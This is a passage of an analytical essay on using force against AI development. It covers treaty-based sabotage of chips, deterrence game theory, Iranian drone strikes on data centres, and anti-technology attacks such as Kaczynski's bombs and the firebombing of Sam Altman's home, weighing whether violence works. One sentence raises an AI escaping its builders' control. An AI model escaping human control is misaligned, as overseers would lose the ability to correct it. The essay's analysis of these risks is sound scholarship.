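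Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no country suddenly gains absolute power. If so, governments will have little reason to attack, and protecting computers will reduce the temptation further. But if recursive self-improvement does produce a sudden leap, the same protection will stop anybody from interfering. Protecting computers would also do nothing about an AI that escaped its builders' control, the danger that led Leitl and Yudkowsky to consider force. Whether to prefer Mazarr's plan or keep the ability to interfere therefore depends on how large one thinks that danger is.

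Abecassis wanted to set the red line earlier. He thought governments should react to advanced chip factories or large collections of chips, years before anyone had AIs capable of doing research. Factories and chips are much easier to monitor, though the world would have to give up or postpone some of AI's benefits. The draft treaty, which appeared seven months later, draws the line roughly there.

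### Force under a treaty

Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, each member would promise not to build a superintelligence. Members would also have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent anyone from building one in countries that had not joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less. Its members that have nuclear weapons promise not to help other countries get them, but no member has to allow an attack on a country that tries. The drafters thought this would be too weak for superintelligence, because a single success anywhere could be fatal.

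Under the draft, only members could own or operate AI chips and factories that, if unsupervised, might lead to a superintelligence. In the members' view, a country that stayed out would therefore lose the right to have a large data centre. If any country went ahead, whether or not it was a member, members would first use sanctions and appeal to the Security Council, unless there was no time. They could then sabotage or destroy the hardware, as long as they did no more than was necessary and did not use the danger as a pretext for conquest. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

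These rules solve part of the problem that defeated MAIM. A government can watch for a large collection of unregistered chips more easily than it can judge how much of a company's research its AIs are doing. Expelling inspectors is also a much clearer signal than training a slightly better model, though not a perfect one. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years while it had no stockpiles of banned weapons, which helped convince other governments that it had them.

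The promise not to retaliate offers limited protection because it binds only the members, and the country under attack may never have signed. If that country has nuclear weapons, its neighbours' promise not to retaliate won't protect anyone from it.

Existing nuclear safeguards leave the decision to more people and take much longer. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a serious breach, its 35-member board can report the country to the Security Council. In September 2005 the board found that Iran had broken its obligations, and it reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, fifteen months after the finding. The board made a similar finding about North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested a bomb thirteen years later. The Council has never expressly authorised force solely to stop a country from building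 nuclear weapons.

A country with enough chips could finish a very large training run within days, so the drafters have good reason not to wait for the Council. But that speed also leaves little time to check the evidence, and letting members act on their own judgement brings back the unilateralist's curse. The word "reasonable" doesn't help much if each member decides what is reasonable. In the early years, when only the United States and China would have enough power to enforce the rules, either could block action against itself by being too dangerous to attack.

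Force may matter less than both models assume. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for everyone that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce limits once leaders understood the danger. The paper treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to winning but will race if it expects the other to.

Some invented payoffs show how this works. Suppose each of two rival governments values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6 (because it might lose control of the AI or provoke a war), racing against its rival at 3, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability c, restraint is worth 10c and racing is worth 6c + 3(1 − c). Restraint is better when c is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Inspectors who raised each side's confidence above that level could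 sustain mutual restraint without punishing anyone.

If racing alone were worth 12, however, racing would be better at every value of c, and only a threat could change the decision. So whether force is necessary depends largely on whether leaders believe they could win safely. A treaty also has to work even when governments disagree about this, since a single government with enough chips could restart the race.

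### What governments had said by November 2026

Governments have moved towards talking, which both Hendrycks and his critics recommended. After President Trump and President Xi held a summit in September 2026, their governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing used "AI".

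*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported a speech by Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, on 10 November. He said that talks between the two countries would continue around a summit in Shenzhen the following week, and that they were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but said that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

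A direct channel could prevent the sort of mistake Arnold described, because a government that saw something alarming could ask about it before acting. But it would not enforce limits, since the terms the two governments announced neither cap training nor penalize a country that goes too far. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he sees more to gain from winning than *The Manhattan Trap* assumes.

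Mazarr saw little sign that the United States or China was thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Abecassis had asked in 2025 why governments weren't already sabotaging AI projects, if the danger was as obvious as the theory claimed. Going by Mazarr's account, the reason is that neither government yet believes the other is about to win.

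### Data centres hit in a war

By then a government had attacked data centres, but for other reasons. At the start of March 2026, after the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and the power supply, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have attacked Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain again, this time with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

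Iran was retaliating in a regional war and wasn't trying to slow anyone's AI research. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* compared the targets to the oil facilities, ports and power plants that armies have traditionally attacked to hurt an enemy's economy. The data centres provided computing for banks, other businesses and government departments.

The attacks are some evidence that force could work. The fences and guards around data centres are meant to stop intruders, not drones. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September. A small attack can therefore put an expensive building out of use for at least six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the hardware is vulnerable.

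The effect on the work was much smaller. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions, and early disruption was local and limited. However, Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some customers had permanently lost data. An AI developer would lose its model in this way only if it had kept every copy in the same place.

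Iran's drone strikes in the Emirates and Bahrain are almost no guide to how a conflict between the United States and China might escalate. Neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, and the strikes took place during a war that was already under way. A peacetime attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would start a conflict between two nuclear powers.

They also show how hard it might be to tell an attack meant to stop an AI project from an ordinary military strike. During a war, a data centre that serves the enemy's armed forces may be a lawful target for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could use this as a pretext, while a government with only a military aim might be suspected of trying to stop the project. If the rival believed that its bid for superintelligence was the real target, it might hurry to finish.

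## Has anyone used violence against AI research, and what did it achieve?

Private attackers targeted computer scientists decades before Iranian drones hit a data centre. Between May 1978 and April 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent or planted 16 bombs that killed three people and injured 23. The dead were a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and the head of a forestry lobby, none of them researchers. Two bombs in June 1993 badly injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter.

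In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing if a major newspaper printed his manifesto, which argued that industrial society was destroying human freedom and that people should overthrow it. The *Washington Post* printed it that September, on the advice of the FBI and the Attorney General. The FBI arrested him in April 1996, after his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, received life sentences without parole, and died in prison in 2023.

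Kaczynski's bombs did not slow computing research, but they brought his manifesto readers. Joy read a passage from it in an early copy of Kurzweil's book, which named the author only on the next page. The passage argues that people might drift into depending on machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy, a friend of Gelernter's, called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, and had felt he could easily be the next target. He still saw some merit in the reasoning, and began showing the passage to friends to see how they reacted when they learned who had written it.

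Joy also used Kaczynski as an example of the danger. He wrote that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, because the new technologies would let one such person do far more harm. Joy's case for relinquishment therefore drew on both Kaczynski's writing and his crimes. The argument probably did not need the bombings, since Joy also quoted a similarly gloomy forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec had published in the ordinary way.

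### The attacks in Mexico

A Mexican group calling itself Individuals Tending to the Wild admired Kaczynski and shared the Extropians' fear of grey goo. It claimed responsibility for a parcel bomb that injured a worker at a university north of Mexico City in April 2011, and for another that injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology that August. One of the professors, Armando Herrera Corral, ran a centre that helped to turn research into businesses, and the other, Alejandro Aceves López, worked on robotics. Both survived. Nobody appears to have been convicted of either attack.

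The group's claims are poor evidence of what it did. It said it had killed Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist shot in Cuernavaca in November 2011, but nobody has confirmed this. In 2017 it claimed responsibility for the death of a young woman on a university campus in Mexico City, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of killing her.

Mexican universities tightened their security, and nanotechnology research continued. Herrera Corral's brother Gerardo, a physicist, answered the bombers within weeks in a *Nature* article, *Stand up against the anti-technology terrorists* (2011).

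### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious attack so far on anyone in the AI industry came on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026), he had tried to break the building's glass doors and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

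Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years, and possession of an unregistered firearm. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, arson and attempted criminal threats, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) gives the state penalties as 19 years to life.

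The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told the court in April that this was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). By July she was saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). In June, detectives were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel about a room on his behalf, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

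Several news reports said that prosecutors were treating the case as domestic terrorism. The U.S. Attorney said only that they would do so if the evidence showed that the suspect had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

The motive resembles the reasoning in the debate of 2000. The federal complaint describes a document, *Your Last Warning*, that Moreno-Gama was carrying when police arrested him. It discussed "our impending extinction", called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and asked others to join him. Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026) quotes a line in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". On the prosecutors' account, then, he wanted many other people to make the same judgement. In the calculation for many independent judges, the chance that somebody acts wrongly rises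 towards certainty as their number grows. If the defence is right about psychosis, the document shows how an ill man understood an argument he had read, and is weaker evidence of what healthy people who accept the argument will do.

### Other attacks and threats

Four days before the fire at Altman's house, an attacker fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had publicly supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning for it five days before the shooting. The police had announced no arrest by 24 October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

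The other incidents were less violent. In November 2025 a man threatened OpenAI's San Francisco office, which locked its doors for a time (HNGN, *Man Charged With Attempted Arson and Murder After Throwing Incendiary Device*, 2026). In September 2026 protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti reading "Burn the Data Centers" (Wilkins, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, 2026). The same month Gliha and Freeman described threats to local officials and arrests at public meetings across the United States (*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, 2026).

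The grievances vary widely. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared extinction, while opponents of Gibson's data centre worried about water, electricity and pollution. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found in May that the most common threat made online was to sabotage data centres, and traced the anger mainly to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, examined the two April attacks. According to Exame's summary of the study, both met its definition of terrorism because the attackers seemed to intend to kill and to intimidate a wider public. The researchers found no link between the attacks and no organised campaign. They worried less about growing opposition to AI than about some opponents coming to see violence as legitimate and necessary. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), published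 in the West Point journal CTC Sentinel, noted that research on AI and terrorism had mostly been about how terrorists might use AI, with remarkably little on such opponents.

### How each side responded

The main AI-safety groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, also had to explain its connection to Moreno-Gama, who had joined its online forum about two years before. It said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, one of which its moderators had flagged as ambiguous. None explicitly called for violence. His lawyer said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures, according to the Associated Press (2026).

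PauseAI's disclosure was sensible, since reporters would have found the messages anyway. It also shows how little an organisation can do about a member like this. A forum can ban people who call for violence, but PauseAI says he hadn't done so.

Technology leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley soon blamed anti-AI rhetoric for both attacks, according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026). Fortune's headline for an Associated Press story, Lozano and Oyekanmi's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), called the suspect an "AI doomer", a label for anyone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Altman responded more mildly, writing that anxiety about the technology was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric", according to Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's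 Sam Altman* (2026). Yudkowsky answered the harsher accusations in his 2026 essay on lawful force.

Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that some experts blamed AI companies for creating desperation by describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable. This is plausible, because someone who believes that no peaceful measure can work has one less reason to avoid violence. But the same objection applies to campaigners who say that everyone will certainly die.

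The government sided with the company, as it would have with almost any victim of arson. An FBI official promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders" and the firms that drive the economy. After the attack, officials who wanted to regulate OpenAI were dealing, at least for a while, with the victim of a crime as well as a powerful company.

### What destroying crop trials achieved

The attacks on AI are too few and too recent to show what a sustained campaign would do, but the destruction of genetically modified crops lasted for well over a decade. Yudkowsky cited it against Leitl's rule on 1 October 2000, eleven days after a jury in Norwich acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists of criminal damage for cutting down a field of modified maize. The activists did not deny cutting it down, but argued that they had acted to protect neighbouring crops.

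Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist, later counted about 80 attacks on modified-crop experiments in *Destruction of public and governmental experiments of GMO in Europe* (2012). He included only research by universities and government institutes, so the total with company trials would be higher. Kuntz is a strong critic of the activists, but others can check the incidents he lists. In August 2010, for example, about 60 people tore up vines in Colmar that a French public institute was testing for resistance to a virus. The institute had consulted local residents about the trial.

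European researchers notified the authorities of more than 250 field trials of genetically modified crops in 1997, but only about ten a year by the mid-2010s. Nobody can say with confidence how much of this decline the vandals caused, because most of the public already disliked the technology. Over the same period, supermarkets removed modified food from their shelves because customers did not want it, and European governments approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. When the German chemical company BASF moved its plant-science headquarters to the United States in 2012, it cited a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

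The effect of attacks on research costs is easier to measure. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2011) studied trials of modified wheat in Switzerland, where activists had damaged the plots in 2008. For every euro spent on research, another 78 cents went on security, 31 cents on biosafety and 17 cents on government oversight. Each euro of research therefore cost 2.26 euros in total, compared with 1.48 euros if no security had been needed. The threat of attack reduced the research a team could do on a fixed budget by about a third.

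British scientists had more success with persuasion. In 2012 activists announced they would destroy a trial of modified wheat at Rothamsted, a research station north of London. The scientists published a video asking them to talk instead, thousands of people signed a petition in support, and the trial went ahead behind a fence. Because it was completed, the scientists learned that the wheat, which they had hoped would repel aphids, did not do so in the field.

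Research on genetically modified crops collapsed only in Europe. Farmers elsewhere, mostly in the Americas, planted about 190 million hectares of them in 2019, and European farmers feed their animals imported modified soya. This was acceptable to a campaigner who wanted local fields free of such plants, but a similar result would be useless to someone who feared a superintelligence, which would be equally dangerous wherever it was built.

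A crop trial is also much easier to stop than an AI project. A season's plants cannot be copied, as software can, and the growers often worked for public institutes with little money. A company that spends billions on chips could easily afford more guards. Attacks would therefore hurt university groups most, including those that study how to make AI safe or check companies' claims.

### Do violent campaigns work?

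Political scientists have compared violent and nonviolent movements on a larger scale. In their 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works*, later expanded into a book, Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Their preferred explanation was that many more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and that soldiers are more reluctant to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours.

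Critics have raised several problems with this comparison. People may turn to violence mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, in which case violent campaigns would have done badly with any method. Many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent also included riots. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), by Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, found that unarmed violence by crowds was associated with steps towards democracy in authoritarian countries. The success rates have also changed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones.

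For AI, the greater problem is that the data leave out the most relevant cases. Every campaign had at least 1,000 participants, which excludes a lone attacker with a list of names, and none was trying to stop a technology.

*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), by Max Abrahms, examined 28 groups that the American government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 3 of their 42 policy aims, or 7 per cent. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. Abrahms thought this was because the public inferred from the attacks that these groups wanted to destroy their society, whatever they demanded. Other scholars cited the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 as a counterexample. Spanish voters changed their government three days later, and the new one withdrew its troops from Iraq, as it had promised before the bombings. The causes of that outcome are complicated,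 but the case is enough to rule out the claim that terrorism never works.

Another argument for violence is that it makes peaceful campaigners look reasonable. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested it in online experiments about animal rights and climate change. People who read about a group with radical tactics became more supportive of a separate, moderate group with the same cause. But the radicals in these stories did not try to murder anyone, and the effect depends on readers seeing two separate groups. After the attack on Altman, journalists looked for connections between the suspect and PauseAI, and opponents treated the whole movement as one group.

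The study also measured support for a cause, not whether the cause won. An international ban on superintelligence would need years of cooperation from legislators, diplomats and police forces, and many of them would find it harder to side with a movement they associated with attacks on people's homes. The shots in Indianapolis came after the rezoning vote, and the fire in San Francisco burned a gate. Neither attack is known to have delayed any AI research.
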